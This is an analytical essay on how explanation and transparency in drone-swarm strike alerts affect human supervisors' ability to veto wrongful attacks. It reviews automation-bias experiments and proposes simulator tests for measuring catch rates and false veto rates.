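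In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) varied the display and used financial incentives to make some decisions riskier than others. Participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission, with advice from a program that was sometimes wrong. They could check the advice with a calculator, but doing so cost them money, much as checking takes up a swarm supervisor's time.

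When the stakes were high, participants checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice, but reported a higher workload. The more transparent display led them to check less, and they no longer took extra time over high-risk decisions. It did not make their decisions more accurate.

Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit, which is reasonable if the display gives people what they would otherwise have worked out themselves. The benefit is doubtful for a veto, because a written reason might replace the supervisor's own look at the truck. The reason comes from the same classifier as the label, so it isn't an independent check on the label.

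#### Picking out a hostile ship

*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) used a task closer to a swarm supervisor's. Participants steered a ship on a simplified screen among six others, one of which was either hunting or shadowing them. They moved one step at a time, watched which ship reacted, and identified it when they felt sure. In earlier experiments, people working without help were right only about half the time.

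This time, a fairly accurate program highlighted the most suspicious ship after each move, and half the participants also saw a statement of why. The highlighting made people faster and more accurate, although they still fell short of the best possible performance. The statement had little effect on any aspect of performance. The researchers recruited 128 people and excluded two for inattention.

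Patton and colleagues suggest that explanations may fail because people don't attend to them. People have to divide their attention between printed reasons and whatever they are supposed to be watching, which becomes more difficult as the task gets harder. A supervisor trying to read about the tubes while looking at them would have the same problem. The participants were members of the public working online, so naval officers might have made more use of the statement.

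### How robust the benefit is

Patton and colleagues cite two reviews and a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. These found that showing a machine's reasoning usually improved the combined performance of person and machine, especially when the person was responding to a recommendation. Showing only an outline of the plan generally did not. But some experiments found no improvement, and in at least one, transparency may have made performance worse.

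More information can also confuse people. In an experiment Bhaskara describes, a program advised people guiding a military convoy to change route. One version gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. Another also gave the age of the fog report, which seemed to make the advice ambiguous. Bhaskara counts this among the experiments in which extra information worsened performance. Adding a date to the truck alert could have the same effect unless the supervisor knows how old is too old.

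*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) separated the effects of additional information and recommendations, which most experiments combine. Participants again chose uncrewed vehicles for missions. Recommendations made them faster and more accurate overall, but worse at telling whether the information on the screen was accurate. Additional information made decisions faster and lowered workload, but significantly improved accuracy only when a recommendation came with it. The researchers think people examined the information more closely when they had no recommendation to follow.

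In a swarm's alert, the label "rocket launcher" works as a recommendation. Removing it might make the supervisor look harder at the evidence, but it might also make the average decision slower and less accurate. A commander who cares most about catching the rare wrongful strike could still prefer to remove it, though the experiment measured choices between vehicles and did not test vetoes.

The results on time and accuracy differ more than the general verdict suggests.

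| Experiment | Effect of more information on accuracy | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Better | No increase |
| Stowers and colleagues | Better | Slower |
| Loft and colleagues | No improvement | Faster, by removing the delay on high-risk decisions |
| Patton and colleagues | Little effect | Little effect |
| *Deciphering Automation Transparency* | Better only with a recommendation | Faster |

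None of the four experiments that reported workload found a significant increase from the added information. Chen and colleagues had expected an increase because operators would have more to read.

The times probably differ because information saves time when it replaces work and takes time when it adds work. Someone comparing vehicles on fuel and speed benefits from seeing how the program compared them. A supervisor looking at a truck has no such comparison to skip, though the information might save them from searching for the right part of the picture. In Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, a more transparent display did not offset the harm from cutting the time limit from 25 to 12 seconds.

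*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied clinicians who mark arousals in sleep recordings. AI suggestions with explanations gave the most reliable results when clinicians used them as a targeted quality check, but the work took longer. The study measured accuracy by agreement with the same standard used to train the AI, so it couldn't reveal errors in that standard. It recommends this kind of help when accuracy is critical, and quicker help when the volume of work matters more. Accuracy is critical in a decision to kill someone, but a short veto window leaves time only for the quicker kind of help.

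### Evidence for and against

The reasons shown with a conclusion usually support it. Software explaining the truck's label would list the long tubes but not the lack of a mount beneath them. A US Navy project tried to solve this problem by showing the evidence for and against a conclusion.

The project, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), followed the USS *Vincennes*' accidental shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, describe the display it developed for a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer, who together decide how to respond to approaching aircraft. One panel, the "basis for assessment", listed four things about a selected aircraft:

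- the evidence for the current assessment;
- the evidence against it;
- what was still unknown;
- the assumptions someone would have to make to accept it.

The officers could also select another assessment and see how well the same data fitted it. The list of assumptions was meant to prompt action. For example, if a threat assessment assumed that an aircraft carried a weapon, the captain could send a friendly plane to look.

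In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison explain that people tend to form a few explanations early and stick to them. They hoped that showing the contrary evidence clearly would counter this and so prevent some attacks on friendly forces. They also distinguish a command display, which gives the user an instruction without the reasons, from a status display, which presents the situation. The original truck alert is closer to a command display. It announces a strike that the supervisor can veto, but apart from the picture it gives mostly conclusions without the evidence behind them.

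#### What the Navy's test found

Eight expert teams each went through four simulated peacekeeping scenarios, two with the new display beside their usual equipment and two without it. The scenarios packed many ambiguous aircraft and ships into a short time. With the new display, teams:

- identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, though not late;
- were significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats;
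- spent less time asking one another to clarify the situation.

The officers rated the whole display 5.97 out of 7 for usefulness. But the researchers lacked the resources to test each panel separately, so the results don't show how much the evidence list contributed. The officers looked most often at other panels, which showed an aircraft's track and the actions due. They said the evidence list helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to use it. They also found panels that were mostly text harder to use.

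The published results show improvement in recognising threats and responding to them. They don't report how many harmless aircraft were wrongly attacked, so the claim that the evidence list prevents such attacks rests on its design and the officers' ratings. According to Hutchins and colleagues, the list was meant for more detailed analysis, and three other panels were meant for quickly deciding whether to shoot.

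#### Showing how much each piece counts

*Air Threat Assessment*, a later Navy study by Liebhaber and Feher of how officers judge aircraft, reports that officers typically used 6 to 13 of 18 possible cues and relied most on six, starting with where the aircraft came from. They first formed an idea of what kind of aircraft it was, then compared the cues with what they expected of that kind. When a cue didn't fit, they sometimes explained it away. The study found no sign that conflicting data made officers change their minds about the kind of aircraft.

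If swarm supervisors behave the same way, the order of information in the alert matters a great deal. A supervisor who reads "rocket launcher" first may treat everything after it as a detail about a launcher, including evidence that the target is something else.

Liebhaber and Feher proposed a revised panel with the most important cues at the top. Bars to the left of each cue show how much it raises the threat rating, and bars to the right show how much it lowers it. The bar lengths show at a glance whether the rating depends mostly on one cue. Experienced officers preferred this to text alone, but the researchers had not yet run a usability test.

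A swarm could cut the idea down to three short lines, with position or colour in place of headings.

| Line | On the truck alert (invented) | Words |
|---|---|---|
| For | Long tubes on back | 4 |
| Against | Water main works nearby | 4 |
| Unknown | Mount hidden | 2 |

The three lines take 2.5 seconds to read. That leaves 4.5 seconds for the picture and the decision, up from 3.25 on the original alert, because the lines replace text that mostly repeats the label.

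The line showing evidence against the attack is the hardest to produce. A classifier trained only on images has no information about water mains, so someone has to give the swarm that report and a program has to connect it with the truck. If nobody does, the line will be blank. A blank could mean the software searched several sources and found nothing, or had nothing to search. The alert should distinguish the two, for example with "no reports found" and "no reports available". Otherwise the supervisor may take a lack of information as support for the strike.

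### Gathering the evidence in one place

The published study closest to a swarm supervisor's screen is Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021). They designed a display for small search-and-rescue drones that act by themselves while a person watches. A drone might fly lower because it has detected mist, or start following something it has identified as a person.

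They first showed recordings of the display to 26 students. When several events happened together, 83 per cent of the students couldn't understand or check them all. One complained that the information needed to follow an explanation was scattered across the screen. The researchers then made several changes:

- They put the explanation and the relevant video frames in a single box.
- They wrote each event and the drone's response together, next to the drone on the map.
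- They showed the detailed box only when the drone's confidence was below a threshold. Otherwise, a coloured border marked the drone as acting by itself.

Putting the evidence in one box saves the supervisor from searching for it, when even a glance at the wrong part of the screen takes a fifth of a second. Some later participants looked at the pictures in the box instead of the full video. But the box held frames that supported the drone's decision. If a swarm chose the truck's picture this way, it would probably pick the angle from which the truck looks most like a launcher. The alert should also include the frame with the lowest launcher score. If the truck scored 0.97 from behind and 0.55 from the side, the supervisor needs to see the side view.

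#### Short explanations and long ones

The researchers tested the revised display with 78 people recruited online, who each answered questions about one of five recordings, and seven people with drone experience, who watched all five. Two of the recordings showed the same events, a false report of mist and a real person, but one gave short explanations and the other gave detailed ones. Among the online participants, 64 per cent of those given short explanations understood both events and the drones' responses, compared with 48 per cent of those given detailed ones.

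The groups were small, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The short version didn't make the task feel easier. Its median workload was 86 on a 100-point scale, compared with 84.5 for the detailed version. On average, participants correctly reported about four details of what was happening, however many events there were. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang therefore recommend limiting an explanation to four critical pieces of information, whereas the original truck alert has six lines and a picture.

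Participants had more trouble with wrong reports than with long ones. In one recording, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to follow it. Most online participants understood what the drone was doing, but they answered only 23 per cent of the questions about the real situation correctly. In another recording, where a drone correctly reported mist, they answered 62.5 per cent correctly. Five of the seven experienced participants also believed the object was a person.

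Inattention doesn't fully explain this. When they had only one event to follow, 81 per cent of the online participants looked at the video or said they wanted to, and their most common complaint was that objects in it were hard to recognise. An explanation that directs people to video evidence can't help them if the picture is unclear.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more inclined to accept the drones' mistakes. Their experiment doesn't establish that, because every recording included some explanation. They would have needed a comparison group who watched the same mistake without one.

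### When the machine is confidently wrong

Showing detail only when confidence is low relies on the classifier's score to reveal its errors, and it leaves out the detail for the most dangerous errors, which are the ones with high scores. The rule does save the supervisor's attention for doubtful cases, and if the classifier is well calibrated, low scores mark the cases most likely to be wrong.

In the recording with short explanations and a false report of mist, both drones were highly confident, so the display left out the detailed box. All seven experienced participants confirmed that the person was real, but only two noticed that the other drone had made a mistake. The detailed version of the same events didn't solve the problem, since five of the seven found the person but were unsure about the mist.

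A swarm makes the flaw worse because it sends alerts only for high scores. If alerts start at 0.9 and the detailed box appears only below 0.9, the box never appears. If the designer raises the box's threshold to 0.95, the truck gets a box at 0.92 but would lose it if a different angle raised the score to 0.98. Under the earlier assumptions, where one truck in 50 is a launcher, half of all trucks scoring 0.98 are civilian. The supervisor would see the least evidence about them, and might learn to read a missing box as a sign that nothing needs checking.

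Designers can base the choice on something other than the score. The box could appear when:

- no source outside the swarm has confirmed the target;
- two drones disagree about it;
- the image is unlike the training data;
- a report from the area suggests a harmless explanation.

The first and last of these would have flagged the truck at any score, provided that somebody had reported the water main.

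Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also suggest giving more detail when an unwarranted action would do more harm. In search and rescue, a drone that abandons its search to follow a ball would get a more detailed alert than one that slows down for mist. But in an armed swarm every alert is for a strike, so every alert would get the detailed box, and two at once would overload the supervisor again. The swarm can avoid that by keeping the second drone circling until the supervisor has dealt with the first alert.

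## Whether a compressed alert supports judgment or only reassures

A compressed alert supports judgment if it helps supervisors veto a larger share of wrongful attacks without a matching rise in false vetoes. It only reassures if it makes them more confident, or readier to accept attacks, without making them better at telling wrongful attacks from correct ones.

The catch rate can't by itself show whether a compressed alert supports judgment or only reassures, because an operator who vetoed every engagement would catch every error. Praise from users, like that given to the Canadian checklist, can't show it either.

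### Measuring the difference

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed partly from work on radar, separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they give one of the answers. For vetoes, the two measures are

sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false veto rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false veto rate)]

where the false veto rate is the share of correct attacks that the supervisor stops, and z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For example, z is 0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent. A sensitivity of zero means that the supervisor vetoes correct attacks as often as wrongful ones. A higher criterion means more willingness to let strikes pass.

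Suppose an army replaces display A with display B and gets these results.

| (Invented results) | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 60% | 30% |
| False veto rate | 10% | 3% |
| Sensitivity | 1.53 | 1.36 |
| Criterion | 0.51 | 1.20 |

Supervisors using B are slightly worse at telling the attacks apart and much more willing to let them happen. If sensitivity had stayed at 1.53 and supervisors had only become permissive enough to lower false vetoes to 3 per cent, the catch rate would have been 36 per cent. Greater permissiveness therefore accounts for about 24 of the 30 points lost, and poorer discrimination for the other six.

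B allows more wrongful strikes than A, but its higher overall accuracy could easily make it look like an improvement. If the swarm proposes 100 wrongful attacks and 1,900 correct ones, supervisors make the right choice 88.5 per cent of the time with A and 93.7 per cent with B. Wrongful strikes rise from 40 to 70, while correct attacks rise by 133, or about four for each extra wrongful strike. Overall accuracy doesn't show this trade-off because it gives equal weight to approving a wrongful attack and vetoing a correct one.

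The formulas count silence as a decision, even if the supervisor never looked at the alert. If supervisors using A never see half their alerts, both rates halve and their sensitivity appears to fall from 1.53 to 1.12, although they judge the alerts they do see as well as before. A test therefore has to record which alerts supervisors looked at.

Sensitivity can also rise without preventing any wrongful strikes. In the student experiment on confidence labels, the more transparent display raised sensitivity from about 1.6 to 2.0, going by the group averages. Nearly all of the gain came from students rejecting good advice less often, rather than catching bad advice more often. The same change in a swarm's alert would lead operators to veto fewer correct attacks, but it would do almost nothing to protect the driver of the truck carrying pipes.

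### Advice that contained no information

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) came close to measuring reassurance by itself, because participants received random advice.

In their first experiment, 135 students directed a simulated drone to 12 places. At each one, eight aerial pictures of buildings appeared for 0.65 seconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. A humanoid robot then gave its opinion, and the student answered again, rated their confidence again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had shown the students pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously.

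The robot agreed with half of each student's answers and disagreed with the other half, regardless of whether the answers were correct. The students didn't know this, though the robot had warned them that it could make mistakes.

When the robot disagreed, students changed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time. In 61.9 per cent of all disagreements, their decision about the missile went against their first identification. Their first identifications were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but after the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent, little better than chance. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen.

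The second experiment, with 423 adults online, produced a larger effect. Participants deferred to the machine in 67.3 per cent of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. Some worked with a talking humanoid, some with a talking machine that had no human features, and some with a machine that gave its opinions in a text box, much as a swarm's alert would. The text-box group still deferred in 65.1 per cent of disagreements, so a plain display offers little protection against deference.

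#### What happened to confidence

When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident in both experiments, even though its agreement was random and so no evidence that they were right. This is reassurance in the sense defined above. A supervisor who thinks the tubes on the truck might be launch tubes, and then reads "rocket launcher", may become more confident in the same way. Some of that confidence would be justified, since a real classifier does better than chance, but the classifier and the supervisor are looking at the same pixels, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence.

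People who kept their answer when the robot disagreed lost eight or nine points of confidence. Those who changed their answer had been less confident to begin with, at about 49 points in the first experiment compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. Changing it didn't make them more confident in the first experiment and added only four points in the second. Many people therefore reversed a decision about killing without being convinced the new answer was right.

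#### How much carries over to a veto

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military target identification. It tested participants' memory for a symbol, and when the picture reappeared, it contained nothing they could use to check their answer. A supervisor looking at the truck can search for a mount under the tubes, and so might defer less. The participants were also civilians, and they never learned whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to discover that the robot was useless.

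Deferring to the robot was reasonable given what people believed. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. Their mistake was rating the robot that highly without evidence. A swarm's classifier may deserve more trust, but deferring to it would still let its errors through.

Participants in the experiments made a first judgment before they heard the advice, whereas the supervisor sees the truck's label at the same time as the picture and may never form a separate judgment. That might make deference worse, but the experiments didn't test it.

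The results from Holbrook and colleagues cast some doubt on a popular remedy, making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. The paper suggests giving people time to deliberate before the advice appears, or showing advice only on request, because such measures reduced over-reliance in a study of meal planning. But its own participants had as long as they liked to give a first answer, and still abandoned it in most disagreements with the machine. Committing first probably helps less when people are unsure of what they saw.

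More encouragingly, people were less willing to change "civilians" to "enemies" than the reverse, which suggests some resistance to bad advice to kill. That reluctance would help more in an approval system than in a veto system, where an unsure person has to act to stop the attack.

### Nine countries and one military academy

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for it among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to judge each of ten aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and the participants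 could change their answers.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers after its advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that they come to understand its limits as they learn more.

But changing an answer is right when the advice is correct, so the curve mostly shows how willing people were to follow the AI, which is closer to the criterion than to sensitivity. Another of their results is better evidence of discrimination. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. Training supervisors in how classifiers fail might therefore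 help them choose when to disagree, not just make them warier.

Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, hardly better than guessing. Much of the experiment therefore tested people who could not do the task on their own, which should not be true of a trained supervisor.

#### The cadets

The best recent test with military participants is in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

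The comparison covers only the easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough detail to determine the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimate that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and background in AI.

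They also report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of rounds. The 44.4 per cent can't stand in for a false veto rate, because the researchers' table seems to include rounds in which correct advice matched the cadet's first answer, so there was nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four ninths of them, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the table has 516. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right, so such matches must have happened often. The similar rates are therefore doubtful evidence that the cadets resisted bad advice better without refusing more good advice.

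Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they read that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they read that it was still being tested. Civilians barely reacted to the difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and paying attention to test records is sensible in real life. But in the experiment the "tested" adviser was right no more often than the other, so the group with military training was more influenced by a reassuring line of text that did not indicate better advice.

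The cadets were student volunteers, not experienced operators, and the civilians had taken part three years earlier. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove West Point's training caused the difference. Their study also measured only mistakes of following bad advice, not failures to act, and a missed veto can be a failure to act. They cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. Results from people who had to answer each time may therefore make a veto system look safer than it is.

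### Where people disagree

Designers of decision aids generally believe that a good summary helps people judge. Anthony Pfaff, who directs the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, has written that explainable AI lets people judge a model's accuracy, risk and fairness. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) accept that automation bias can lead knowledgeable users into obvious errors, but argue that training, design and better procedures can reduce it. Pilots avoided more stalls when they could see an icing program's confidence, which is good evidence for the designers' view, though the pilots could correct a mistake and a swarm supervisor can't. If the designers are right about swarms, supervisors should have higher sensitivity with the full alert than with the picture alone, given the same time.

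In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) are much less optimistic about human oversight. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied several that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. They argue that as machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision and were left with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". An operator who has done little of the work has to understand a fast-moving situation and find the machine's mistake, and in practice can often do little more than approve its answer.

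One of Bode and Watts's cases had about the same time limit as the truck alert. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian Tor-M1 missile crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board. According to an Iranian commander, the crew had received warnings of incoming cruise missiles, mistook the airliner for one, and couldn't reach their superiors. They had about ten seconds to decide. The aircraft's speed, height and position in a civilian corridor all suggested an airliner. The system's mode is uncertain, but Bode and Watts think the misidentification suggests manual operation. If so, a person made the decision, and the evidence against it was available in principle.

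Bode and Watts chose cases that had gone wrong, so they can't show how often operators catch errors. Air defence crews also face threats they must respond to immediately, while a drone can usually circle again. The argument is still hard to dismiss when an operator has only ten seconds to veto, and it leads to three conditions that an army could check. Operators need to understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, understand the situation around the target, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice instead of over-trusting it.

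In *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) thinks the last few seconds before an engagement get too much attention. People design an autonomous weapon, give it a mission, and decide when and where to use it, so he wants Pentagon policy to define human judgment across the whole engagement process. His framework has four parts: certifying the people who plan for and use these weapons, setting out what commanders must do before a launch, restricting targets and situations, and investigating what goes wrong. He argues that a legal engagement planned by trained staff already contains the judgment needed to launch.

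Schraagen points out in *Bounded Autonomy* that choosing targets can take hundreds of people months of work. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) objects that "human in the loop" sets no minimum for the quality of a person's involvement, and calls for meaningful human control at several stages of developing and using AI.

Much of the risk to the truck's driver does depend on decisions made before launch. A commander who keeps the swarm out of districts where launchers are rare may save more civilians than any improvement to the display. But the mission's planners approved a category of target and an area, not this truck, and they couldn't have known that a crew would be laying a water main there this morning. The duty to cancel an attack when the target turns out to be civilian also applies after launch, so earlier judgment can't fully replace a working veto.

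Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified in September 2026 before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said, as Oliverio reported. She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm. She added that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system.

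Her point applies even more strongly to a veto. Pressing an approval button at least shows that somebody responded. When a strike goes ahead because nobody vetoed it, the log looks the same whether the supervisor studied the truck for ten seconds or was dealing with another alert. To show that its supervisors are in control, an army needs evidence that they stop wrongful attacks. No published figure can be found for how often supervisors do so when using a swarm's veto alert.

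### How to test a real display

To measure the catch rate in a simulator, an army could first fly its drones over vehicles that testers had already identified, run the swarm's software on the recordings, and collect the incorrect alerts. Real errors are better than invented ones, which may be too easy to spot. The collection should include mistakes that different parts of the alert might reveal, such as a lookalike vehicle, a child walking towards the target, an outdated map entry and a position 20 metres off.

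Testers would then mix these wrong alerts with correct ones and show them to the people who would do the job. The wrong alerts have to be rare, because if half the alerts are wrong, supervisors will become more suspicious than they would be on a real mission, and the test will overstate how often they catch errors. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

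Rare errors make the test long but not impractical. Testers need about 170 wrong alerts for each display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 60 and 45 per cent. If one alert in 20 is wrong, that means 3,400 alerts per display, or about 28 hours at two a minute. Testers would actually need somewhat more, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

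#### Removing one part at a time

The truck alert has a picture, a label, a confidence score, a harm estimate, a location line and a rules line. Testers could compare the full alert with six versions that each leave out one of these. Testing all seven versions would take about 200 hours, or five hours for each of 40 supervisors.

| Version (invented results) | Catch rate | False veto rate | Sensitivity | Criterion |
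|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full alert | 45% | 6% | 1.43 | 0.84 |
| Without the rules line | 56% | 9% | 1.49 | 0.59 |
| Without the picture | 12% | 6% | 0.38 | 1.36 |

Removing the "all passed" line from the alert hardly changes how well supervisors tell the two kinds of attack apart, but they veto more of both, so the line had mainly been reassuring them. Removing the picture takes away most of their ability to tell the attacks apart.

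Testing an alert by removing one part at a time can miss lines that repeat each other. If the label and the rules line both reassure the supervisor, removing either one may change nothing because the other remains. Testers should therefore also start with the picture alone and add one part at a time.

#### Making the conditions realistic

The testers must include the radio delay in the countdown and count a veto that arrives too late as a missed error. They should send some alerts in pairs and some several hours into a shift. They should also repeat the comparison with windows of 20 and 30 seconds, since the time experiments suggest that a better display may not make up for less time. If ten extra seconds raise the catch rate more than any redesign does, the army should focus on sending the alert earlier.

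An eye tracker can show whether the supervisor looked at each alert, which separates errors of judgment from errors of attention. Supervisors in the simulator can also rate their confidence after a small random sample of alerts, since asking every time would make them think harder than they normally do. These ratings are most revealing for wrongful strikes that the supervisor saw and let through. If adding a line to the alert makes supervisors more confident about those strikes but doesn't lead them to veto a larger share of wrongful strikes, the line is only reassuring them.

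The same sessions can check the three conditions Bode and Watts set. Before the test, supervisors can list the vehicles they think the classifier confuses with launchers. During it, testers can occasionally blank the screen and ask supervisors what was near the target. The planted errors show whether supervisors can challenge the machine's choice. Testers could examine Deveraux's claim by running the same flights with a tighter permitted area and comparing how many wrongful strikes that prevents with how many the best display prevents.

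Commanders should set the lowest acceptable catch rate and the highest acceptable false veto rate before they see any results. Otherwise they may be tempted to accept whatever the display achieves. People outside the company that built the software should choose the planted errors, because the company's engineers will probably have fixed the ones they thought of.
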